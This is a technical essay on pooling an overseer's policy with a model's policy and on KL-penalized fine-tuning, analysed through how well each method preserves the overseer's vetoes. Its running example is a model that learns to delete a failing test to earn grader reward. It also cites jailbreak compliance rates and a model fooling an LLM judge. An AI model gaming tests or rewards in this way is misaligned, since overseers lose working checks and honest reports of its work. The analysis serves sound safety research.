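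Training also discourages a model from giving any word a probability of zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that a model's loss on an observed word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word, which is infinite if the probability was zero. When training can't establish which words have a true probability of zero, the model therefore minimizes its expected loss by giving every word some probability. The paper describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform smoothing distribution. If smoothing made up 5 percent of the mixture and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, a forbidden token would have a probability of about one in a million.

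In practice, a model that usually refuses a harmful request may still give compliance a small probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of them when it gave its single most probable answer. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once for 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. When such a model represents the overseer, the weights determine how small the probability of compliance stays in the pool.

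### How weights dilute a small probability

Let g be the geometric pool with weight w on the overseer. For any two outputs a and b, the factor Z cancels from the ratio g(a)/g(b), and taking logarithms gives

log( g(a)/g(b) ) = w · log( o(a)/o(b) ) + (1 − w) · log( m(a)/m(b) )

The log-odds of a against b in the pool are the weighted average of the members' log-odds. A hard veto has log-odds of minus infinity, so the average cannot be finite. A soft veto has finite log-odds, and averaging moves them toward the model's.

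Suppose the overseer gives deleting the test a probability of one in a million, moving that probability from asking for help, while the model's policy stays at (0.30, 0.40, 0.05, 0.25). Deletion is then 500,000 times less likely than a careful fix under the overseer's policy, but only 1.2 times less likely under the model's. With equal weights, deletion is about 775 times less likely than a careful fix in the pool, the square root of 500,000 · 1.2. Its probability is about 0.0006, some 630 times the overseer's figure. With a weight of 0.1 on the overseer, deletion has a probability of about 0.09.

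At equal weights, the overseer would have to give deletion a probability of about 2.5 in a trillion to bring the pooled probability down to one in a million. Few people or models can estimate probabilities that finely. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

A deletion probability of 0.00063 per decision adds up over many decisions. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − (1 − 0.00063)^1000, or about 47 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under the overseer's own policy. If the decisions are not independent, deletions may cluster, but the expected number is still 0.63.

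One breach can also lead to others. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, with uniform smoothing added. Once it samples a word that never followed those four in its training data, it has no useful counts for the next word, and the text turns into nonsense. An overseer's policy learned from demonstrations has a similar gap, because the overseer never deleted a test and so never showed what to do after deleting one.

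### Raising the weight or cutting to zero

The obvious remedy is to give the overseer more weight:

| Overseer's weight | Careful fix | Quick patch | Ask for help | Delete the test | Multiple of overseer's figure | Chance of a deletion in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 88,000 | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.0006 | 630 | 47% |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.00003 | 26 | 2.5% |
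| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.000004 | 3.7 | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.000002 | 1.9 | 0.2% |

The pool multiplies the overseer's probability for an output y by (m(y)/o(y))^(1 − w) / Z. If the overseer wants a soft veto with allowance R, the weight on the model must therefore satisfy

1 − w ≤ log( R · Z ) / log( m(y)/o(y) )

for every output that the model makes more likely than the overseer does. With R = 2, the overseer in the example needs a weight of about 0.95. If the overseer's figure for deletion were one in a billion, the weight would have to be about 0.965. A stricter overseer thus needs more weight to keep the same proportional protection, and a weight fixed in advance has to suit the prompt on which the policies differ most. (Weights can also vary by state, which brings problems of its own.) At 0.95 the combined policy is almost the overseer's own, so there is little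 reason left to consult the model.

The penalty coefficient in KL-regularized fine-tuning acts as a weight of this kind.

The other remedy is a cutoff, which sets every probability in o below some threshold to zero and rescales the rest before pooling. In the example, any threshold between one in a million and 0.2 removes only deletion. The geometric pool then gives deletion zero probability at every weight, so the weight can again be chosen to suit the other three actions.

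Choosing a threshold is harder when nobody knows which small probabilities stand for prohibitions. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a high enough threshold removes every output whose true probability is zero. Suppose a model of the overseer never gives an output less than 0.9 times its true probability. The outputs the overseer actually uses then have a total probability of at least 0.9 under the model, which leaves at most 0.1 for everything forbidden. A threshold of 0.1 therefore removes every forbidden output, but it also removes anything the overseer does less than about one time in ten. The guarantee also depends on an error bound that developers can rarely check. If the model gives a forbidden output a higher probability than a permitted one, no threshold can remove the first and keep the second.

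Common cutoffs can rule out reasonable choices. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after the word "Donald", so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 allows no other continuation. If an overseer makes a careful fix 96 percent of the time, the same cutoff would forbid asking for help. Hewitt and colleagues instead remove a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to how spread out the distribution is.

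A model can also learn which actions to give zero probability. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) replaces the softmax with entmax, which can produce exact zeros during both training and generation, so no separate threshold is needed. However, the model learns these zeros from data, so they may not correspond to prohibitions. Where the overseer has written rules, setting the probabilities of the listed actions to zero directly is more reliable than using a threshold or entmax. A threshold is then only a supplement for harmful actions that nobody thought to list.

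### The model's veto, and how to remove it

The veto effect, as Lee and colleagues call it, also applies to the model's probabilities, and a near-zero probability is almost as damaging as an exact zero. Suppose training has almost eliminated requests for help, so m = (0.35, 0.40, 0.000001, 0.25), and a cutoff has already set the overseer's probability of deletion to zero. With equal weights, the chance of asking for help falls from the overseer's 0.30 to about 0.0008, or once in 1,300 decisions. Even with a weight of 0.95 on the overseer, the chance is only 0.19.

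The same problem arises when engineers track moving objects with several sensors. Koliander and colleagues note that geometric pooling is more sensitive to missed detections, where one sensor fails to register a real object, and linear pooling to false alarms. For an overseer, a deletion that gets through is like a false alarm, and a request for help that disappears is like a missed detection. Changing w cannot prevent both errors, because w does not determine whose zeros the pool keeps.

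A small change before pooling does. Replace m with

m*(y) = (1 − ε) · m(y) + ε · o(y)

for a small positive ε (epsilon), and then take the geometric pool of o and m*. If o(y) is zero, the numerator o(y)^w · m*(y)^(1 − w) is still zero, so the overseer's hard veto survives. If o(y) is positive, m*(y) is at least ε · o(y), and the numerator is at least

o(y)^w · ( ε · o(y) )^(1 − w) = ε^(1 − w) · o(y)

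Z is at most one, because a weighted geometric average never exceeds the arithmetic average with the same weights. Dividing by Z therefore cannot lower this figure, and the combination gives every output at least ε^(1 − w) times its probability under the overseer's policy. With equal weights and ε = 0.1, that minimum is about 0.32 times the overseer's probability. If the model never asks for help, the repaired pool gives asking a probability of 0.12, whereas the ordinary pool gives it zero.

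Mixing a little of m into o would destroy the veto, because both members would then give deletion a positive probability. Mixing o into the finished pool would be safe but weaker, since the floor would be only ε times the overseer's probability. Angell and colleagues use a similar mixture to keep the KL divergence between a model and a deliberately altered copy finite. They blend the original into the copy so that the copy can produce everything the original can.

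The repair loses external Bayesianity because its first step is a linear average. It also doesn't protect a soft veto, since the average still dilutes an overseer's probability of one in a million. A developer who wants both protections has to apply the cutoff to o before mixing o into m.

### When the overseer rules out too much, or the policies barely overlap

A cutoff or too few demonstrations can make the overseer's policy assign zero probability to actions that nobody meant to forbid. The geometric pool rules out these actions just as it does the intended vetoes, however much weight the model gets. For example, if the rules permit reverting the last commit but the demonstrations never include it, the combined agent can never do it.

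The remedy is to keep the zeros that come from rules and give a little probability to the permitted actions that have none. Suppose the overseer's policy now gives 0.01 to reverting, with its other probabilities scaled down to match, and the model's policy gives 0.25 to a careful fix, 0.35 to a quick patch, 0.05 to asking, 0.19 to deletion and 0.16 to reverting. An equally weighted pool then reverts about 5 percent of the time and still never deletes the test. The dilution that weakens a soft veto is useful here, because the model's policy raises a small probability that the overseer has no reason to keep small.

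When the policies have no output in common, the ordinary geometric pool is undefined, but the repaired pool returns exactly the overseer's policy. The numerator is zero for outputs that only the model uses. For every other output, it is o(y) times the same constant, which rescaling removes. An overseer who permits only asking for help therefore gets an agent that only asks for help, which may be useless but is what the overseer specified.

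If tiny probabilities replace the zeros, the pool is defined but may follow neither policy. Suppose the overseer asks for help 99 percent of the time, makes a quick patch 1 percent of the time and deletes the test once in a million. The model deletes the test 99 percent of the time, makes a quick patch 1 percent of the time and asks for help once in a million. Their equally weighted pool makes a quick patch 83 percent of the time. This would make sense for two well-informed forecasters who each had strong evidence against the other's favourite, but for two policies it means that the system usually takes an action both almost always avoid. Z is only 0.012 here, so a very small Z can serve as a warning that the policies have little in common.

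### Learning weights from results

A developer can learn the weight from past cases instead of choosing it by hand. This requires a record of the right action in each case, perhaps from later review, and it treats both policies as forecasts of that action. The usual measure of success is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the right action. Log loss is the negative of this score.

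Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove a guarantee for weights that are already fixed. They compare a combined forecast with the expected score from picking one member at random, with the weights as probabilities. Under the log score, the geometric pool beats random choice by the same amount whatever happens, and no other forecast has a better worst case. The definition of the pool shows how large the gain is:

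log g(y) − ( w · log o(y) + (1 − w) · log m(y) ) = −log Z

In the coding example with equal weights, the gain is 0.23 for every action. With an overseer weight of 0.1, it is still 0.20, even though the pool then deletes the test 9 percent of the time. The theorem justifies the geometric rule for given weights but does not determine which weights to use.

The same paper shows how to learn weights when the score is bounded, meaning that the loss on any single case is limited. After each case, the method adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the score. Over T cases, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights in hindsight by at most a constant multiple of √T. This excess is called regret, and its average per case shrinks toward zero as T grows. The result holds however accurate the members are. It covers the quadratic score, which penalizes squared errors, but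 the paper pairs that score with the linear pool, which has no veto.

Because the log score is unbounded, a geometric pool's weights cannot be learned without further assumptions. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give a counterexample with two members. In the first round, whichever member has at least half the weight gives probability e^(−T) to an outcome that then occurs, while the other gives it one half. The pool loses at least about T/2. The other member is perfect from then on, so the learner can never make up the loss.

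They exclude such cases by assuming that every member is calibrated. When a calibrated member reports on four actions, it gives the right one a probability of one in a million or less in at most four cases per million. Under this assumption, their algorithm has expected regret of order √T · log T compared with the best fixed weights. It must choose its weights before seeing the members' reports, since otherwise it could produce almost any forecast by adjusting the weights. Approximate calibration is enough if no member understates the probability of any outcome by more than a constant factor. A prohibition can easily break this condition. If an overseer gives deletion a probability of one in a million as a matter of policy, but reviewers later find that one test in a hundred was obsolete and should have been deleted, the overseer's figure is too low by a factor of 10,000.

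### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Even when these assumptions hold, the learned weight can be wrong for a veto. Suppose reviewers find that a careful fix was right in 40 percent of past cases, a quick patch in 48 percent, asking for help in 12 percent and deletion in none. Neither member understates any of these frequencies by more than a factor of 2.4, so the regret guarantee applies. With the overseer's soft veto at one in a million, the results are:

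| | Overseer's weight | Average log loss | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight for average loss | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.0006 |
| Soft veto with R = 2 | 0.95 | 1.17 | 0.000002 |
| Cutoff first, then best weight | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0 |

A successful learning algorithm would move the weight toward 0.33, where deletion is more than 5,000 times as likely as the overseer allows. The log score does not measure harm. It depends only on the probability given to the right action, so putting half a percent on deleting tests worsens the score by the same amount as putting half a percent on any harmless mistake, about 0.005 per case in this example. Getting the share of quick patches right affects the average score far more, and this shifts the weight toward the model.

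The quadratic score is even less sensitive to small probabilities. Neyman and Roughgarden observe in the earlier paper that it treats 0.01 and 0.001 as very similar, while the log score treats them as quite different. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) designed a score for estimates of very small probabilities that measures errors mainly as ratios and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Their own estimation method beat the strongest older one in most tests when both errors counted about equally, but the older method, which tends to overestimate, could win when underestimates were penalized much more. Scoring estimates this way requires knowing the true probabilities, so it suits controlled tests but not learning from ordinary results.

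Ordinary test results also contain little information about rare actions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event with probability μ turns up about once in 1/μ runs. A developer would need about 1,600 decisions to expect one deletion from the equally weighted pool, and about half a million to expect one at a weight of 0.95. A test of a few hundred decisions would probably not distinguish the two. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They use this pattern to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

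The last row of the table suggests that it is better to enforce the veto with a cutoff or a rule and to learn the weight from results. Once the probability of deletion is set to zero, the overseer's weight that minimizes average loss can fall to 0.22 without affecting the veto, and the average loss is slightly lower than the best weight achieves with the soft veto. Results from ordinary cases can then determine how much the model should influence the choice among permitted actions. If the overseer cannot supply exact zeros, the inequality for 1 − w sets a minimum for the overseer's weight, and learning should only search above that minimum.

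## Combining the policies by fine-tuning with a KL penalty

A system that pools two policies when it acts has to run both models for every decision. Fine-tuning can build the combination into a single model instead. The developer chooses a reference policy and a reward r(y), a number that scores each output, and trains the model to earn reward without moving far from the reference. If the overseer's policy o serves as the reference, training looks for the policy q that maximizes

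J(q) = expected reward under q − β · KL(q||o)

The coefficient β (beta) sets how much extra reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence from the overseer's policy. KL(q||o) is infinite if q gives any probability to an output that o gives zero probability, so those outputs stay at zero. The penalty does much less to keep small positive probabilities small, so an action that the overseer almost never takes can become common if it is highly rewarded.

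### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximizes J is the reference multiplied by an exponential of the reward and rescaled:

q*(y) = o(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this in a few lines. By the formula, log q*(y) equals log o(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence from any candidate q to q* gives

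KL(q||q*) = KL(q||o) − (expected reward under q)/β + log Z = log Z − J(q)/β

and therefore J(q) = β · ( log Z − KL(q||q*) ). Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise, so J is highest exactly at q*. Dymetman assumes a reference without zeros. If o has zeros, the same algebra applies to the permitted outputs, since any policy that allows a forbidden one scores minus infinity.

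Z cancels when we compare two outputs a and b. As *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes, the log-odds at the optimum are the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β:

log( q*(a)/q*(b) ) = log( o(a)/o(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

Suppose an automatic grader in the coding example gives a careful fix 1 point, a quick patch 2, a request for help 0 and a deleted test 5, because deleting the test is the fastest way to a clean report. The table shows the best policy when the overseer's policy is o = (0.50, 0.20, 0.30, 0) with a probability of one in a million moved from asking for help to deleting the test. The last column shows the probability that the best policy gives deletion when the overseer gives it exactly zero.

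| β | Careful fix | Quick patch | Ask for help | Delete, from one in a million | Delete, from exact zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.0003 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.1 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 1 | 0 |

At β = 0.25, deletion's 3-point reward lead over a quick patch adds 12 to its log-odds relative to the patch. Those log-odds are −12.2 under the overseer's policy, so the reward almost cancels them. Halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 makes deletion about 300 times as likely. The overseer asks for help in three cases out of ten, but these requests nearly disappear because the grader gives them no points.

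These figures describe the optimum, which training may not reach. Reinforcement learning can only reward actions that the model samples. A standard run in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) has 102,400 attempts. If each attempt were one decision, and an action's probability stayed at its starting value of one in a million, the run would have about a 10 percent chance of sampling that action at least once. A soft veto may therefore survive a short run by accident, but a developer can't count on that in longer runs.

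### The reward as a member of the pool

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for q* as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and q* as the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward is perfectly accurate, so the model loses the variety it started with. Their interpretation also distinguishes between defining the wrong target and approximating the right one badly in training.

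The formula is also a multiplicative pool. Rescaling exp(r(y)/β) to sum to one gives a second distribution, s, which depends only on the reward. In the example with β = 1, s is about (0.02, 0.05, 0.01, 0.93). The optimum is proportional to o(y) · s(y), which is the multiplicative pool of o and s with a uniform base.

Of the two members, only o can veto an output. An exponential is never zero, so a low reward makes an output rarer without ruling it out. Korbak and colleagues describe an alternative for absolute rules, such as a rule that a dialogue system must never curse. It replaces the exponential with a factor that is 0 for unacceptable outputs and 1 for all others, which vetoes the unacceptable outputs whatever the reference is.

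Fine-tuning with a KL penalty often lacks the separate evidence that would justify a multiplicative pool. If developers train the reference policy on an overseer's demonstrations and the reward model on the same overseer's ratings, the fine-tuned model becomes more one-sided than the overseer.

An entropy bonus turns the multiplicative pool into a geometric one. Such a bonus pays the model for keeping its distribution spread out, and it has the same effect as a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, as Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. With coefficient η (eta) on the bonus, the best policy is

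q(y) = o(y)^( β/(β + η) ) · exp( r(y)/(β + η) ) / Z

Let m be the policy that the reward and the bonus would produce without the overseer, which is proportional to exp(r(y)/η). The exponential in the formula is then m(y) to the power η/(β + η), up to a constant factor, so the formula gives the geometric pool of o and m with weight w = β/(β + η) on the overseer. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) train toward targets of the same form, a power of the reference times an exponential of the reward, but they set the power directly.

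The bonus addresses one of the overseer's concerns but worsens another. With β and η both at 1, the best policy in the example is about (0.40, 0.41, 0.19, 0.004). Asking for help is almost twice as likely as without the bonus, but deletion is nearly 90 times as likely, because the square root raises the overseer's probability of deletion from one in a million to one in a thousand.

If each stage of training takes the previous stage's result as its reference, the order of the rewards doesn't affect the final policy, because each stage just multiplies in another exponential. Suppose the developer splits the grader's points into a reward for speed, (0, 1, 0, 4), and a reward for passing the tests, (1, 1, 0, 1). Starting from o with β = 1, training on speed gives (0.37, 0.40, 0.22, 0), and then training on passing gives (0.43, 0.47, 0.10, 0). The opposite order gives (0.62, 0.25, 0.14, 0) after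 the first stage and the same final policy after the second. If the second stage instead uses o as its reference, its optimum doesn't depend on the first reward.

External Bayesianity applies here too, with exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood function. If training reaches the optimum, training a separate model from each of two references and then pooling the models geometrically gives the same policy as pooling the references first and training once. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so their results may depend on the order of pooling and training.

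### Which penalties keep a veto

The KL divergence is one of several ways to measure how far a policy has moved, and the choice decides whether exact zeros survive. Reversing its direction is enough to lose them, because outputs that the overseer never produces add nothing to KL(o||q). Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, give the best policy under this penalty as

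q(y) = β · o(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

where the constant λ (lambda) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula covers only outputs that the reference uses. If a forbidden output earns a high enough reward, λ stops at that reward, and the forbidden output takes all the remaining probability. With β = 0.25 in the example, the three permitted actions get 0.06 between them and deletion gets 0.94. Only a β of about 4 or more keeps deletion at zero.

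This direction does protect rare permitted actions. Aminian and colleagues note that it forces the trained policy to give some probability to every action the reference could take, while the usual direction lets the trained policy drop some of those actions.

The chi-squared divergence is the sum of (q(y) − o(y))²/o(y) over all outputs. It is infinite whenever q gives positive probability to an output that has zero probability under o, so using it as the penalty preserves hard vetoes. The best policy is then o(y) multiplied by 1 + (r(y) − λ)/(2β), or by zero where that factor is negative. Because the factor grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, this penalty also preserves soft vetoes much better.

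Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability. This holds even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted policy. With a limit of 0.1, the best policy in the example moves 0.1 of probability from asking for help, which has the lowest reward, to deletion.

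The table compares the four as penalties with the same coefficient, 0.25. The first four columns of numbers use the original o, which gives deletion a probability of exactly zero.

| Penalty | Careful fix | Quick patch | Ask for help | Delete, from exact zero | Delete, from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, usual direction | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Chi-squared | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.000009 |
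| KL, reversed | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Vetoes hold when α is at least 1. Chi-squared is twice the α-divergence at α = 2, so vetoes hold under a chi-squared penalty, as they do under the usual KL penalty.

No penalty in the table protects both things the overseer cares about. The chi-squared penalty limits deletion of the test to about nine times the overseer's rate but eliminates requests for help. The reversed KL penalty preserves the most requests for help, but the resulting policy deletes the test almost every time. A developer who uses chi-squared or the usual KL penalty has to reward asking for help separately.

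### Several reference policies

A developer may want the model to stay near two references at once, such as an overseer's policy and an earlier version of the model. The natural objective subtracts a weighted average of the KL divergences to each. Aminian and colleagues prove that this has the same optimum as a single penalty toward the weighted geometric pool of the references. With the usual direction of KL, the best policy is

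q(y) = geometric pool of the references(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

With the reversed direction, the single reference is the linear pool of the separate references. The direction of the divergence therefore determines the pooling rule, whether or not the developer thinks of it as a choice. Aminian and colleagues describe the original direction as covering the intersection of what the references allow, and the reversed direction as covering the union.

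With the original o and m = (0.30, 0.40, 0.05, 0.25) as equally weighted references, the grader's rewards, and β = 1, the usual direction of the KL penalty gives (0.32, 0.64, 0.04, 0), which keeps the overseer's veto. The reversed direction gives about (0.10, 0.09, 0.03, 0.78). If the penalty runs in the reversed direction, a developer who adds the earlier model as a second reference to preserve its skills also brings in its habit of deleting tests.

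Before this exact solution, Le and colleagues used an approximation, described by Aminian and colleagues, that maximizes a lower bound on the objective and pools the references by a weighted harmonic mean. The approximation has an advantage for an overseer, because its harmonic mean protects soft vetoes better than the exact solution's geometric mean. Both methods then multiply the pool by the same exponential of the reward.

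### Resetting the reference each round

Some developers replace the reference with the latest version of the model at regular intervals. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why this helps training. They construct a task on which the starting model finds a best answer within about six tries on average, and prove that ordinary policy-gradient training can still need exponentially many steps. The average reward rises throughout, but the probability of a best answer first falls almost to zero, and the model then learns very slowly. A penalty toward the fixed starting model does not prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the model to come near the maximum reward, and a weak penalty counteracts the fall only after most of it has happened. When the reference is regularly replaced, the penalty can be strong in every round,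 and the model still reaches the maximum through a series of small changes.

Each round multiplies the policy by exp(r(y)/β) again, which makes resets useful for training but dangerous for a soft veto. After t rounds, the best policy is o(y) · exp(t · r(y)/β), rescaled. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) states the equivalent result that t rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by t. In the coding example with β = 1 and a soft veto of one in a million, the probability of deletion after each of the first five rounds is 0.00005, 0.0015, 0.035, 0.44 and 0.94.

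The penalty reported during training can stay small while the policy moves far from the overseer's. In the fourth round, the policy's divergence from its current reference is only 0.8, but its divergence from the overseer's policy is 6.1. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep measuring the divergence from the original one. An action with probability zero in o still has probability zero after any number of rounds, but the policy comes to concentrate on quick patches, and requests for help vanish.

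The equivalence is between optimal policies, and the results of actual training differ. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a separate reward model. For a model with a billion parameters, resets raised the share of summaries preferred to the reference summaries from 62 to 78 percent. No penalty with a fixed reference matched this at any β. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the long training between resets, which brings the model to regions where the reward is more accurate. For the largest Qwen model in the comparison, resets made almost no difference.

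*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, November 2026) extends the analysis to several models that observe one another. In every round, each model takes as its reference a weighted geometric average of the current policies of the models it observes, possibly including itself, and then applies its own reward. The initial policies give every output positive probability, and influence can travel from every model to every other.

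Vojnović proves that the log-odds between any two outputs then change linearly with the number of rounds, at a rate common to all models. That rate is a weighted sum of the models' reward gaps, where each model's weight is its long-run share of the network's attention divided by its β. All the models eventually concentrate on the output with the highest weighted sum of rewards. The initial policies add only a constant to the log-odds, which the linear term eventually outweighs. If an overseer's policy is one of the initial policies and keeps updating with the others, its soft vetoes have no lasting effect.

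A single member that never updates prevents this collapse, as long as every other model observes it directly or through a chain of others. Every output then keeps a positive probability. The same kind of calculation shows how strong such an anchor has to be for one model. Suppose each round's reference is a geometric pool with weight a on the fixed overseer's policy and 1 − a on the model's own latest policy. The process settles where another round changes nothing:

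log q(y) = a · log o(y) + (1 − a) · log q(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Solving for q(y) gives o(y) · exp( r(y)/(a · β) ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A permanent anchor with weight a therefore has the same effect as a single round with β multiplied by a. With β = 1, the probability of deletion is 0.0015 when the overseer's weight is one half, but 0.44 when it is one quarter. In one of Vojnović's examples, two models each give a frozen checkpoint a weight of 0.2, and each model's own reward ends up multiplied by five.

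### Reward errors that the penalty does not contain

The grader in the coding example is clearly wrong to give deletion the most points. A KL penalty limits how far the model can exploit such an error but does not correct the reward. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge and recommends improving the reward itself.

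The KL penalty does not protect against some errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards with heavy tails under the reference, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high expected reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Such a policy may be no more useful than the reference, because all of its extra reward may come from error.

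The proof works by raising the probability of very rare outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose the reference produces some output once in a trillion times, and a faulty reward model gives it a million points. Raising its probability to one in 100,000 adds 10 points to the expected reward and only about 0.00015 to the KL divergence. If the probability of high rewards fell exponentially instead, gaining 10 points this way would add about 10 to the divergence, however extreme the outputs. The divergence in the example is small even though the output has become ten million times as likely, which is a large violation of the soft veto. The maximum KL divergence would detect this violation because it depends on the largest ratio instead of the average.

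Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. They searched for high-scoring nonsense and found a token sequence, but a policy would need a KL divergence of about 13 to produce it 1 percent of the time, and would gain 0.026 points. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, weakening the penalty makes the policy's real quality grow without limit, though they doubt that the errors are independent in practice. A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but a bound alone does not protect a soft veto, since the grader's rewards in the coding example are also bounded.

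Capping the divergence instead of penalizing it does not solve the problem either. Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty but could not tune it. Either the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty kept the agent from learning at all. They switched to a fixed budget for the total divergence. In the coding example, a budget of 1 still allows a policy that deletes the test almost one time in ten when the overseer's policy would delete it one time in a million.

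A reward that records only success or failure limits the damage better, as long as honest work usually succeeds. If the reference succeeds with probability A and a success earns one point, the best policy never makes any output more than 1/A times as likely as the reference does, however small β is. If every action in the example except asking for help produces a clean test report, A is 0.7 and the probability of deletion stays below 1.5 in a million. This limit is too loose to help on tasks like those in *ImpossibleBench*, where only cheating passes. A is then one in a million, and the best policy deletes the test 2 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8 percent of the time at β = 0.05.

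Dymetman proves that with such rewards, the best policy approaches the reference conditioned on success as β approaches zero. This limiting policy keeps the relative probabilities of successful outputs and gives everything else, including requests for help, zero probability. Real networks usually cannot represent it exactly, and a small β then favours the candidate that succeeds most often over the one that best resembles the reference. In one of Dymetman's examples with five outputs, a policy that succeeds 98 percent of the time but puts most of its probability on a single answer beats one that succeeds 93 percent of the time and is otherwise almost ideal. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same weakness. The usual KL penalty discourages outputs that the reference would rarely produce but hardly discourages abandoning good ones, so a model can collapse onto a shortcut that the reference already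 uses. The quick patch in the coding example, which rises from 0.20 to 0.96, is such a shortcut.

Another way to limit the effect of a faulty reward is to score outputs by comparison. In part of Vojnović's analysis, an output's score is the probability that it beats the models' current outputs, so even the strongest preference can't give a score above 1. In one example with three models, the least influential has a very strong preference for one output, and the other two share a mild preference for another. The strong preference decides the outcome when the rewards count at full size, but the shared mild preference decides it when only comparisons count. The same cap would apply to a reward that is large by mistake.

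### How far current training keeps the penalty

Many developers now train without any KL penalty. Mittal and colleagues describe β = 0 as a common choice for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They say the penalty is still used in several large training recipes and for tasks without checkable answers, where models can more easily exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples of models whose developers dropped the penalty for checkable tasks, and Kimi as one whose developers kept it for stability. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek's training and a method called ProRL as examples of resetting the reference. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (November 2026) uses neither a penalty nor a reference model in training.

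When β is zero, the reference and its vetoes drop out of the objective. A trained model may still avoid the outputs its starting version avoided, because it rarely samples them, but the objective does not require this.

Dropping the penalty has hurt training in some experiments but not others. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) reports that dropping it had no noticeable effect on success rates during training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the common training algorithm GRPO collapsed without the penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task. That penalty pulled the model toward the policy that had just generated its training data, so it stabilized learning but did not preserve anyone's standards of behaviour.

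The quality of the reward seems to matter most. Ackermann and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, which it initially solved 37.5 percent of the time. When a fixed rule checked the answers, the model reached about 72 to 73 percent with or without a KL penalty. When another language model judged them, it reached 55.5 percent with the penalty and fell to 1.9 percent without it. In similar runs, a smaller model learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. Discouraging steep changes in the reward during training worked better than the KL penalty, giving 67.8 percent without it.

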